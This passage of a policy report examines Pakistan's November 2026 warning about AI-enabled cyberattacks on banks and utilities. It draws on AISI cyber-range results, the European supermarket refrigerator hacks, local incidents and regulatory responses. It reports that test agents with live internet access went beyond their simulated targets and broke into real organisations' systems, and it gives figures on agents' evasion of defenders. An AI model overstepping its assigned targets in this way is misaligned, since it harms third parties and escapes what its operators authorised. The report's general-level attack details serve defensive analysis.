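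Open models are also cheap. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if the model had failed by chance, but not if it was incapable of completing a step.

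In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it was much weaker at writing them. The best models ran their own code on the target in about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

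Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyber-related material from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The previous version scored 33%, according to The Next Web. The filtering therefore reduced the model's hacking ability but left it far better at hacking than the previous version. Moonshot promised to publish the model's files by 4 November, the day before NCERT's warning.

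O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* ("United Kingdom records increase in AI-driven cyberattacks since September") reports that the NCSC has already seen attackers combine agent software with cheap open models, or buy access to closed ones from illicit resellers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI, however, warned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

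### When test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, agents with live internet access in an AISI exercise went outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs, according to AISI. OpenAI reports that investigators identified 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Anthropic has separately disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during cybersecurity tests.

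In these incidents, the agents' skills also worked on systems that nobody had built for a test, which weakens the objection that simulations are too artificial. The incidents are not evidence of criminal use, because researchers had told the agents to attack something and the agents attacked the wrong target. They also don't show how often an agent would succeed against systems as well protected as a large bank's.

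### What a bank has that the ranges lack

None of these tests used a simulated bank. The targets were fictional companies, an industrial plant and a university, and no agent had to deal with a core banking system or a payment that needs approval. The tests also did not measure credential stuffing against customers' accounts. Zero Energy does show that an agent can start without a login and gain administrator privileges, which is closer to the Indian thefts than to an attack on customers' passwords.

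The most important omission from these tests is an active defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team watching for intruders, and The Last Ones had neither. Both omissions favour the agent, because a long attack gives defenders more chances to stop it. If a bank's staff have a 10% chance of spotting and stopping an intruder at each of 12 steps, an agent that makes no mistakes gets through 28% of the time.

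Agents have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the AISI results are not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". An agent could still succeed if it acted before defenders could respond. AISI's researchers wrote that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" the defenders, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If a bank's security team did not work weekends, an agent would have ample time for a 15-hour run.

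A thief who controls a bank's computers still has to get a payment past transfer limits and checks on the recipient, then move the money through mule accounts before the bank can recall it. The test ranges don't cover these steps. People seem to have handled much of this work in the known criminal cases, and tests of hacking skill are no evidence that agents are good at it.

Criminals can also look for an easier target, while a test agent has to attack the network it is given. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a gang could attempt 100 networks for $16,800. One theft as large as those in India would cover that cost many times over, even if the other 99 attempts failed.

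## The supermarket refrigerator attacks cited in the warning

The attacks on European supermarket refrigerators that NCERT cited took far less skill than the ones AISI simulates in its tests. They came in two waves three weeks apart, and NCERT issued its advisory three days after the second.

### Two nights of spoiled food

In the early hours of 12 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems in shops across France. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and shops had to throw away their fresh and frozen food. The supermarket chain Intermarché alone reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026).

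The known number of French victims doubled within a month. The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) reported at least 350 affected supermarkets on 14 October. On 9 November, France's intelligence and cybersecurity agencies jointly reported 700 affected sites and at least 15 fires, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. The sites in the joint report include small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, though some accounts describe all 700 as supermarkets.

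The October attack's reach beyond France is less certain. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, an Associated Press story, mentions shops in Belgium and the Netherlands. Information Age's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia* adds Spain, Portugal, Poland, Germany and Luxembourg. IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026) attributes a similar list to a single analyst, and the company could not confirm that list with its own internet scans.

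The second wave came on the night of 1–2 November and affected more countries but fewer sites than the first. The Associated Press counted at least six countries, while *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) listed nine. By late November the count was at least 12, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. The most recent count of shops, in *'Of extreme gravity'* (Canelakes, 2026), is at least 115 supermarkets in seven countries.

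Nobody has published a total for the November losses. Cybernews' *Who’s behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that a Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat and that the Irish chain SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen products from 13 stores. Attackers also reached three British meat suppliers, but none lost stock, according to Freedom Bunker's *Britain Quietly Plugs Supermarket Freezer Hole After Hackers Cooked Fridges Across Europe* (2026).

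Attackers also got into cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service that night, through a supplier's remote-monitoring software. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*, alarms alerted the staff, who responded in time to avoid losing any blood products.

### How a freezer becomes an oven

A large shop usually manages its refrigeration through a supervisory controller, a small computer connected to simpler controllers in the cabinets and cold rooms. Each simpler controller compares the temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and turns on the cooling when its cabinet or room gets too warm. A technician can log in to the supervisory controller through a web page, check every cabinet and change its settings without visiting the shop.

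Raising the setpoint is the simplest way to spoil food. A freezer set to 150°C never gets warm enough for its controller to start cooling, so the food slowly warms to shop temperature. In France, frozen food should be kept at −18°C and minced meat below 2°C, according to Outlook India.

Misusing the defrost function is faster. Ice builds up on the evaporator, the cold coil inside the unit, and the system periodically heats the coil to melt the ice. Brief heating does little harm, but in October the attackers forced units to keep defrosting, which explains how some became much hotter than the room.

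From a log of one November attack, the security group Ransom-ISAC found that intruders had read the settings of 31 devices at a commercial site and then made 743 changes, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026). The intruders logged in with the factory username and password, raised setpoints to 110°C and 150°C, muted alarms and locked the keypads that staff could have used to reverse the changes. The log does not record how warm the equipment became or whether any food spoiled.

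Such an attack is easy to automate. In October a technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. At three changes a second, a script would make 743 changes in about four minutes. The same script would work on other controllers of the same model, so a small group could attack hundreds of shops in one night without any AI.

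### Old controllers on the open internet

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, identified the compromised controllers as products of the Danish company Danfoss, the American company Copeland and Copeland's Italian brand Dixell. Danfoss said most of its affected products were old models that no longer received security updates. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, told reporters that the French refrigerators were connected directly to the internet with factory-default passwords.

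Five days before the October attack, an IPinfo scan found 1,331 Danfoss control pages in France that anyone with the address could open. Of these, 1,136 (85%) ran software with known security flaws, including 527 on old controllers that Danfoss no longer supported. More than 1,000 of the pages had been at the same internet addresses six months earlier, so attackers had plenty of time to find them.

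The French authorities have not published exactly how the attackers got in. The attackers may have used default passwords at some shops and software flaws at others. Information Age's *Routers, home appliances at risk after fridge hacks, warns EU* reports that the security company Claroty found flaws in Danfoss and Copeland controllers before the attacks, but this does not prove the attackers used them.

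Exposed controllers could also relay credential stuffing attacks against banks. Help Net Security reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found one controller in Trinidad and Tobago that connected to 10,643 other machines in 17 hours, apparently relaying traffic for other people. SecurityScorecard had low to medium confidence in its overall findings and did not link them to the attacks on supermarkets.

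### Iran, an unclaimed second wave and no sign of AI

The attack looked so simple that Ken Munro, of the British security company Pen Test Partners, at first thought it could be "kids messing around". On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Investigators had found traces of Farsi, internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, and infrastructure and methods that matched the unit's earlier attacks. Iran denies involvement.

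The evidence points to Iran. However, Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, thought the targets looked more like Russia's usual choices and that another state could have hired the Iranian unit, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

France's accusation covers only the October attacks. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed the November attacks, but investigators have not confirmed their claim. Infosecurity Magazine's late-November article links both waves to Iran, which goes further than the French report. The similar methods don't prove that the same attackers carried out both waves, because anyone who can log in to a controller as its administrator can change the same settings.

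NCERT said nobody had confirmed a role for AI. The Associated Press reported on 3 November that there was no evidence of one. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told reporters that "this wasn't an AI attack", and Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said the techniques did not require AI. The French findings published six days later, as newspapers describe them, include a Chinese-made search tool for exposed devices but no AI model.

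AI could have made the attack easier. Claroty said it would need less than 30 minutes with a common AI tool to exploit the flaws it had found. But its researchers already knew the flaws, and as far as anyone knows, the attackers succeeded without AI. The attacks therefore don't support NCERT's claim about AI, though they are good evidence that someone with simple remote access can cause physical damage at hundreds of places in one night.

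### Testing NCERT's advice to utilities

The refrigerator attacks provide some evidence about NCERT's main advice to utilities, which is to find exposed devices, limit remote access, separate operational technology (OT) from office networks and prepare backup procedures.

French operators quickly found and disconnected exposed controllers once they had a reason to. IPinfo compared its scan from before the October attack with one from two days after it:

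| Control pages open to the internet | 6–7 October | 14 October | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danfoss, France | 1,331 | 316 | 76% |
| of which unsupported models | 527 | 64 | 88% |
| of which fully updated | 195 | 54 | 72% |
| Copeland and Dixell, France | 70 | 20 | 71% |
| Danfoss, other countries | 1,197 | about 900 | 25% |

Even the number of fully updated controllers online fell sharply, which indicates that operators mostly disconnected their controllers instead of updating them. Disconnecting was sensible because Danfoss disclosed another critical flaw on 20 November, before it had a fix ready. A shop that had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable if its controller was online.

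Outside France, the number of exposed Copeland and Dixell controllers fell no faster than usual after the October attack. Three weeks later, the second wave struck mainly outside France, and the attackers used Copeland controllers to reach the British meat suppliers. Neither Coker's nor Canelakes's list of countries includes French supermarkets. This is consistent with disconnection having protected French shops, but the November attackers may have chosen other countries for unrelated reasons.

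Two Nordic supermarket chains provide a better comparison, because each had some shops on a central network and some outside it. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Swedish chain ICA told a newspaper its affected stores were connected outside its central network. In Finland, Kesko reported temperature disturbances at several smaller shops whose refrigeration was also outside its central security network, according to Cybernews. The smaller shops may also have had older equipment, so the network might not explain the whole difference between the two groups of shops.

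These cases show the value of keeping controllers off the public internet. They are less informative about separating controllers from office networks, because the attackers seem to have gone straight to the controllers. AISI's simulated industrial attack is more relevant to that question. The ordinary network in front of the equipment stopped one version of Claude Mythos Preview, but the next version sometimes got through. Separation can delay an intruder, but a utility can't assume that it will always keep one out.

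The blood service's attackers came in through a supplier that had a legitimate reason to connect, so limits on remote access have to include contractors. ANSSI's response team recommends that contractors use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only approved users can open. But an intruder who has taken over the contractor's own system may still get through.

Disconnecting equipment also has drawbacks. Shops connect their refrigerators partly because European rules require timed temperature records and an alarm. The French team told operators to check their insurance terms before cutting off the data that controllers send to maintenance companies.

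Manual control works only if somebody notices the attack in time. A British wholesaler saw a refrigerator switch to defrosting and unplugged it. At a supermarket in Stockholm, the attack happened at about 2 a.m. and staff did not discover it for hours. The French attackers also disabled automatic alerts, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *France* reports that Claroty has shown an attacker could turn off the cooling while the controller displays false temperatures. An alarm that depends on the hacked controller may therefore fail when it is most needed. The attack is much like NCERT's scenario of false bank balances, except that here the display is reassuring and hides a real loss. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would serve as an integrity check.

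Energy companies have used manual fallback successfully. In 2023, attackers broke into 22 Danish companies, many of which disconnected from the internet. One compromised firewall left operators unable to see a remote site, so people had to intervene by hand. The attacks did not significantly affect Denmark's critical infrastructure, according to CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023).

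### Why a refinery is harder to wreck

Refineries and power stations normally have safety systems separate from the controllers that run the plant. These systems have their own sensors and shut the process down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. Electricity grids have protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. An attacker who changes a pressure setting is therefore more likely to cause a shutdown than an explosion, though a long shutdown can be very expensive.

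Losing remote control does not necessarily stop the equipment. In December 2025, attackers disabled communications and remote control at more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland during severe winter weather. Electricity and heat supplies continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. The French report on the refrigerators also blames Shahid Kaveh for attacks on small hydroelectric plants that had only "moderate" effects, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran* ("Small French hydroelectric plants hit by cyberattacks attributed to Iran").

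Attackers can interfere with safety systems too. In Global Security Mag's *FBI investigates newly disclosed breach of U.S. water technology supplier*, a security company executive says that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed in July 2026 that attackers had altered industrial controllers to disable safety shutdowns while the operators' screens still looked normal.

Most attackers lack the engineering knowledge to wreck industrial plants, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). At an Israeli food producer, an intruder opened particular valves in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. By contrast, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants had an unfinished sabotage function and deleted itself because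 of a mistake in its code. The supermarket attackers needed much less expertise because they could misuse the controllers' existing defrost function.

### AI in attacks on industrial equipment

The clearest official report of AI-assisted attacks on operational technology (OT) came in August 2026 from several American agencies, including CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. They warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers used by factories, energy companies and farms. CISA called this "an active threat" and said AI greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write such scripts, according to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. The article names no victim and describes physical damage only as a possibility.

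Help Net Security sees the disputed intrusions that Gambit reported at Mexican government bodies as a sign that AI is starting to make up for attackers' lack of engineering knowledge. But the hacker reportedly used AI to steal data, which takes different skills from damaging a machine. AI-written scripts can help an attacker send commands to a controller, but that was already fairly easy. AI would increase the danger more if attackers could reliably use it to work out which commands would destroy the equipment.

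## Pakistan's own incidents and its readiness to act on the warning

Pakistan had several serious security incidents in 2026 before NCERT issued its November warning. Attackers hijacked television broadcasts and encrypted a government body's data, and researchers exposed two years of spying on the police. Nobody has published evidence that AI was involved in any of these incidents. The bank cases that became public involved fraud against customers or a technical fault.

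### Television, ransomware and police records

In March the channel Geo News said its satellite transmission was hacked as the 9 p.m. bulletin began and that an unauthorized message was aired. Other channels reported similar disruption. In an opinion article for Arab News, Mehreen Durrani, an independent strategy professional, writes that one possibility under review was interference with the equipment that sends signals up to the satellite. Dawn's *CERT warns 'hostile actors' could exploit supply chains to target national infrastructure* (2026) reports that the main attack was on Pak-Sat, the state-owned satellite, and that websites and mobile apps were also attacked. An attacker can sometimes override a broadcast with a stronger signal on the same frequency, which takes radio equipment more than hacking skill, but nobody has established that this happened here.

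On 1 July Haider Abbas, NCERT's director general, disclosed that ransomware had hit a government body the week before. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The body recovered its data from backups. Samaa TV reported that Abbas also said in July that NCERT had thwarted all of the more than 400 attacks on Pakistan in 2026 before they could cause major damage. The two statements are consistent only if a successful attack counts as thwarted when the victim recovers from it.

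In the third case, the security company SentinelOne reported on 9 July that Pakistani police had been the target of sustained espionage between February 2024 and April 2026, with Balochistan's force the worst affected. Its researchers identified compromised network equipment and web servers, some of which ran applications for managing criminal and biometric records. They described what the intruders could have reached but did not confirm what was taken. They linked separate activity to suspected Chinese and Indian groups, though this is not an official attribution. Police in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, another province named in the research, said they had no evidence that a core system had been compromised, though one user's login details had been.

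Durrani writes that no public evidence links AI to these incidents. The police espionage was under way by February 2024, more than two years before AISI saw an AI model complete one of its simulated network attacks, so the spies were evidently capable of it without an AI agent.

### Fraud at Pakistani banks

The clearest bank losses of 2026 came through customers' phones. Daily Pakistan's *UBL Customers lose over Rs10 Crore in Shocking Data Leak* (2026) reports that fraudsters, allegedly with help from insiders, used stolen banking data and duplicate SIM cards to take Rs10,458,500 from six customers of the bank UBL. The headline overstates the loss almost tenfold, since Rs10 crore is Rs100 million.

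A duplicate SIM moves the victim's phone number to the criminal's handset. Any login code the bank texts then goes to the criminal, so MFA that relies on text codes does not keep the criminal out. A passkey would not move to the new handset with the phone number.

An older case involved a similar dispute. A customer in the town of Layyah lost Rs1.53 million in 2022 and said somebody had compromised his mobile number, while MCB Bank argued that he had made the payments himself in its app. Daily Pakistan's *MCB ordered to return Rs1.5 Million in Online Banking Fraud Case* reports that the banking ombudsman, the president of Pakistan and the High Court all ruled against the bank before the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed its appeal. One judge remarked that "all hackers are actually present within banking systems themselves". This was a comment from the bench, not a finding about banks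 in general, but the UBL case also involves alleged insiders.

In January 2026, social media users and some news outlets reported a cyberattack on the Bank of Punjab after irregular credit card transactions. The bank denied it and said a temporary fault had let a limited number of existing cardholders make transactions they were not entitled to make, according to Dunya News' *Bank of Punjab denies cyberattack, clarifies credit card glitch behind irregular transactions*. It repeated the denial to the stock exchange on 12 January, according to Profit's *BOP clarifies recent technical issue related to unauthorized transactions* (2026). The bank also called the reported losses exaggerated, but neither article gives a figure from the bank. A bank has obvious reasons to deny a breach, though a false statement to a stock exchange would be a serious risk.

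Fraud against individuals is far larger than any of these cases. *Pakistanis lose Rs8.32b to cyber fraud* (Asghar, 2026) reports losses of Rs8.32 billion and 227,000 people targeted, including several lawmakers. That averages about Rs37,000 per person targeted. This fraud is a serious problem for banks, but the figures do not include attacks on the banks themselves.

Criminals also have many stolen passwords to try. In May 2025 NCERT warned that thieves had stolen the login details of more than 180 million internet users in Pakistan, according to Dawn's *Data protection standards issued for companies to safeguard citizens personal information*. The breach was global, so the figure may include people outside Pakistan. Even a tenth of it would exceed the 10 million pairs in the worked example of credential stuffing.

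### Reports since 5 November

The incidents reported since the warning concern espionage and spyware, not banks. The Express Tribune's *Cyber espionage targets govt entities* (2026) covers a security company's report of spying on government bodies. The company also thought Pakistan was getting better at managing threats.

On 1 December Abbas briefed a Senate committee in private. A lawmaker said afterwards that officials had reported a 123% rise in cyberattacks since the four-day conflict with India in May 2025. Pakistan Times' *Senate Panel Told Cyberattacks on Pakistan Rose 123% After May 2025 Conflict* notes that the public account gave no totals or precise periods. Official incident counts do not obviously support such a rise, since the 98 incidents in early 2026 were about a quarter below the quarterly average for 2025.

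The committee also discussed spyware that can infect a phone through an online advert, without a click. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that the Israeli company Discover-Tech made 139.4 million bids for advertising space associated with Pakistani internet addresses between March and June 2026, according to Arab News' *Pakistan taking measures against increasing Israeli spyware threats, lawmaker says*. A bid is an attempt to show someone an advert, and the records do not establish that any device in Pakistan was infected.

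### What NCERT added in November

Several earlier government advisories covered banks. The one from March 2024, which appears to be *Pakistan's Digital Blackout*, came from the Cabinet Division, not NCERT. *Pakistan's Digital Blackout* is mainly about Indian hacker groups that claimed to have taken down or defaced Pakistani websites, including those of banks. The Cabinet Division called these claims "fake propaganda" but considered attacks on the financial sector imminent. NCERT's concern about false balances is similar to this earlier one, because in both cases people could panic even though their money was safe.

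| Advisory | Main concern | Logins | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | False claims by hacker groups, attacks on banks | No specific advice | Not mentioned |
| April 2025 | Attacks during regional tension | Credential stuffing; passkeys or MFA; no reliance on text codes alone | Deepfakes |
| March 2026 | Attacks during regional tension | Credential stuffing; MFA, preferably with passkeys | Deepfakes |
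| 26 October 2026 | Compromised certificate keys | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated and AI-enabled attacks on banks and infrastructure | Credential stuffing; MFA | Agentic tools, reconnaissance, finding flaws |

The March 2026 advisory largely repeats the one from April 2025. Both describe AI as a means of deception, through deepfakes (realistic fake audio, video or images) that impersonate officials. In November, NCERT described AI as a means of carrying out the attack itself. Its November warning was also the first of the three to mention agentic tools, altered balances and the integrity checks meant to detect them.

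The advice on logins is less specific in accounts of the November advisory, which lack the preference for passkeys over text-message codes that The News' *NCERT issues high-alert advisory over rising cyber threats* (2026) reported in March. ProPakistani described the March advice more strongly, as the elimination of text-based verification. Reporters may have dropped the detail in November, but without it a bank could add text codes, believe it had followed NCERT's advice and remain exposed to the kind of fraud that hit UBL's customers.

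NCERT's advisory of 26 October concerned digital certificates issued by the company eMudhra. Ansari reports that someone had compromised eight of the company's private keys, six for website certificates and two for signing software. A browser uses a website certificate to check that it has reached a bank's real site. An attacker who had a forged certificate and could redirect a customer's traffic could put a false site at the bank's real address. A passkey would not protect the customer, because it relies on that address being genuine. NCERT told organisations to block the affected certificates and update their software. On the same day it issued a separate advisory on the spyware adverts.

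NCERT had also warned about suppliers on 24 March, and it repeated the concern in November. It told institutions to inspect hardware deliveries and verify software updates, and said that relying on one supplier could let a single breach disrupt the banking network or the power grid.

### The State Bank's plan to 2030

The advisory does not bind private banks, so it needs a regulator to back it. The State Bank's main tool is its Cyber Shield strategy, which covers banks, microfinance banks, payment companies and credit bureaus. All of them must align their security programmes with it in phases up to 2030, according to Daily Times' *SBP launches Cyber Shield to boost banking security* (2026).

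The State Bank of Pakistan's *Cyber Shield* says that security has not kept pace with digital banking, which has created a "vulnerable cybersecurity posture". Some institutions struggle to replace old systems, and some boards give cybersecurity little time. Skilled staff are scarce, so institutions depend heavily on outside companies, many of them foreign, over which the State Bank has no direct authority. *Cyber Shield* also cites intelligence reports that payment card data and login details from institutions the State Bank regulates were available on the dark web.

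The strategy has five priorities: stronger defences, better governance, cooperation, a larger skilled workforce and regular revision. The planned actions include:

- controlled attacks that test institutions against realistic threats
- a way of grading how mature each institution's security is
- a two-hour recovery target for the shared systems that clear and settle payments
- a platform for exchanging information about threats
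- a standard framework for reporting incidents
- a financial-sector response team, FinCERT, once the exchange platform is running

These would help against the attacks NCERT described. A controlled attack could show whether a bank notices a botnet at its login page or a strange payment instruction at its API. But the strategy has only a general horizon of 2030, with no dates for individual actions and no penalties. India already has a financial-sector team.

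The State Bank lists ransomware, attacks through suppliers and previously unknown flaws among the threats, but does not mention attackers' use of AI. It can add this later, since it promised at the launch to update the strategy as threats emerge (State Bank of Pakistan, 2026).

### The national framework

The Pakistan Information Security Framework 2026 is broader. The cabinet had approved it by late August, and the government notified it in October. The final version may differ in places from the text that NCERT, also known as PKCERT, published in March as *Pakistan Information Security Framework* (2026).

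The framework's 13 sets of controls cover governance, assets and risk, training, systems and communications, identity and access, data protection, incident response, physical security, data centres and web hosting, software development, supply chains, audits, and critical information infrastructure. Organisations grade themselves on each control from "not compliant" to "fully compliant".

These controls already require much of what NCERT advised in November. Organisations must use MFA suited to the sensitivity of each system, separate internet-connected systems from critical ones, update their software regularly and hold suppliers to security terms. They must keep logs of critical events for at least 12 months and protect them from tampering, which would make it harder for thieves to hide a theft by deleting records, as they did in India. They must also separate test systems from live ones,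 and the thieves in India exploited a lack of such separation. The controls on data require organisations to keep it accurate and consistent, but do not specifically require them to compare the balance in an app with the core record.

Whether a private bank has to comply is less clear. The March text applies to government bodies, public corporations, CERTs and designated critical information infrastructure, so it would cover a private bank only if the bank were designated. *Information security system okayed* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that the information technology ministry thought the government might make the framework a baseline for all public and private organisations. Cyber Shield remains the firmer obligation for a bank that has not been designated.

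Banks also face other new rules. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Pakistan's New Compliance Stack* (2026) lists five regulatory reforms within about nineteen months, including licensing for virtual assets and early work on a data protection law. A bank's few security specialists could easily spend much of that time documenting their controls instead of improving them.

### How soon a victim must report

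The reporting deadlines in the draft framework, described in ProPakistani's *Govt Sets Strict Deadlines for Reporting Cyberattacks* (2026), are longer than the six hours that India's agencies gave financial firms in November.

| Organisation | First report | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, critical information infrastructure | Immediately after verification | Within 72 hours |
| Pakistan, others under the framework | Within 120 hours | No separate deadline |
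| Pakistan, power companies (2022 rules) | In real time, for significant attacks | No separate deadline |
| India, financial firms | Within six hours | No separate deadline |

The reporting deadlines run from verification of an attack, and that starting point matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose a Pakistani bank that counts as critical infrastructure notices strange payments at 6 p.m. on a Friday and its specialists confirm an attack at 10 a.m. on Monday. The first report would be due on Monday morning, 64 hours after the bank noticed the payments, and the detailed one on Thursday. Under a six-hour rule that starts when a firm notices a problem, the bank would have to report by midnight on Friday. Other banks could then look for the same attacker over the weekend, when the Indian thieves preferred to attack.

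A short reporting deadline also has drawbacks, because early reports are often wrong and writing them takes staff away from containing the attack. A brief first alert followed by a fuller account would give early warning and leave staff time to contain the attack and check the facts. Pakistan's framework already has those two stages for critical infrastructure, but the first stage would work better with a time limit on verification.

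Power companies have had a stricter reporting duty for longer. The *IT and OT Assets Security Policy* of NEPRA, the electricity regulator, is based on NEPRA's 2022 rules and requires them to report significant threats or attacks in real time to the regulator and the sector's response team. Yet Abbas said in July that NEPRA and its oil and gas counterpart, OGRA, had made no meaningful progress on cybersecurity strategies. NCERT's November warning covered both sectors.

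### Operations centres and the people to run them

In August 2026, the government opened a national security operations centre at NCERT to watch systems for signs of attack and respond to them. It is also setting up a Federal CERT under NCERT to serve federal institutions and was still recruiting a director, according to Daily Pakistan's *Federal Cyber Emergency Response Team in the Works*.

PhoneWorld's *Pakistan's Own Cyber Monitoring System Now Guarding 1,527 Government Websites* describes a system, developed by NCERT, that checks public websites for defaced pages, malicious scripts and leaked data, and alerts their owners. Only 44 of the websites belong to the banking sector. The system might catch a malicious script that alters what customers see on a bank's public page. Its reported functions do not include monitoring a bank's APIs, failed logins or payments, so the bank has to do that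 itself.

In July Abbas said that public and private organisations had six months, until January 2027, to set up their own operations centres. Under the framework's March text, most organisations only have to study whether they need a centre and whether one is feasible. Durrani points out that Abbas announced the deadline at a conference, and argues that it will become a rule only when the government issues a formal notification with consequences for missing it.

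Staffing would be difficult even with a firm deadline. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and sickness. If each of Pakistan's 55 regulated financial institutions had to build a centre from nothing and keep two analysts on duty at all times, they would need around 550 analysts in total. Large banks presumably have some of these people already, but the State Bank's account of scarce staff suggests that smaller ones will struggle. Durrani recommends shared services for organisations too small to run their own centres.

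### Rules for the banks' own AI

The State Bank plans to issue its first guidelines on AI in banks between January and March 2027. About half of the 55 institutions were using AI or developing systems with it, according to the State Bank's review for 2024. Deputy Governor Saleem Ullah told Arab News that the draft would promote real-time fraud monitoring and protection against false identities. Boards would have to oversee their bank's use of AI and have models tested for reliability and fairness. Customers would get explanations of automated decisions and could ask for a human review.

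Most of this concerns a different risk from the one NCERT warned about. A bank could treat every loan applicant fairly and still lose money to an attacker's AI agent. The guidelines would overlap with the warning where they cover cybersecurity, outside technology suppliers and agentic AI. A bank that lets an AI agent approve payments or change customers' details gives attackers another system to take over or manipulate, so limits on what the agent may do without a person's approval would also limit what attackers could steal through it.

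Neither the State Bank nor any commercial bank appears to have responded publicly to the November advisory. On 6 November, the day after NCERT issued it, the State Bank's governor attended a ceremony for the central bank's new core banking network and data centre, built by the American company Cisco. The Express Tribune's *New core banking network deployed* (2026) quotes a press release describing the system as secure and resilient. The project must have begun long before the advisory, so it was not a response to it. It modernises the central bank's own infrastructure, not the apps and payment systems of commercial banks.

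### Who will check

The government can fairly claim to be building capacity. Within a year it has produced a banking strategy and a national framework and opened an operations centre. It has also begun to regulate auditors. Only firms registered with NCERT may carry out audits under the framework, according to PKCERT's *Framework for the Engagement and Oversight of Registered Firms*. PhoneWorld's *Pakistan Raises the Bar for IT Security Audits with New CERT Policy* reports that firms need at least three years' experience and must renew their registration every two years. NCERT is also recruiting consultants to help organisations apply the framework and prepare for audits, according to PKCERT's *Information Security Consultant Registration Program*.

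Durrani calls this real progress but "the easy part". She thinks such frameworks usually fail for mundane reasons, such as too few analysts, thin budgets, weak enforcement and old systems that nobody is responsible for. She wants independent assessors to check organisations against the framework, send the results to regulators and publish a summary for each sector. She also wants enforceable deadlines for reporting serious incidents, realistic tests of recovery, and routine testing of banks' logins, APIs and outside connections.

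The government's own documents support much of her argument. The State Bank admits the shortage of staff. According to Bhutta, cabinet members discussing the framework asked for clear timelines and an independent third-party audit. The March text requires an internal audit at least once a year. Outside audits by NCERT or a regulator "may" take place, but only data centres must have an independent audit every year. Abbas hoped in July that all institutions would fully implement the standards by the end of 2026, but the October notification left them less than three months to do so.

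Penalties are the weakest part. Abbas called for them in July, which suggests he found the existing rules too weak. The State Bank may be able to use its general powers over banks, but Cyber Shield does not specify what happens to a bank that falls behind. In March 2024 the government demanded a certificate of compliance. It could easily do so again for the November advice, though the certificate's reliability would depend on how well compliance was checked.

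For now, the courts may give banks a stronger financial reason to act than the advisory does. MCB had to bear a customer's loss after fighting the case through every level. If other customers win similar cases, banks will have to cover the losses from every account that a criminal opens with a duplicate SIM, and passkeys will start to look cheap by comparison. But that pressure comes only after a theft, and the customer in Layyah waited years for a final ruling.
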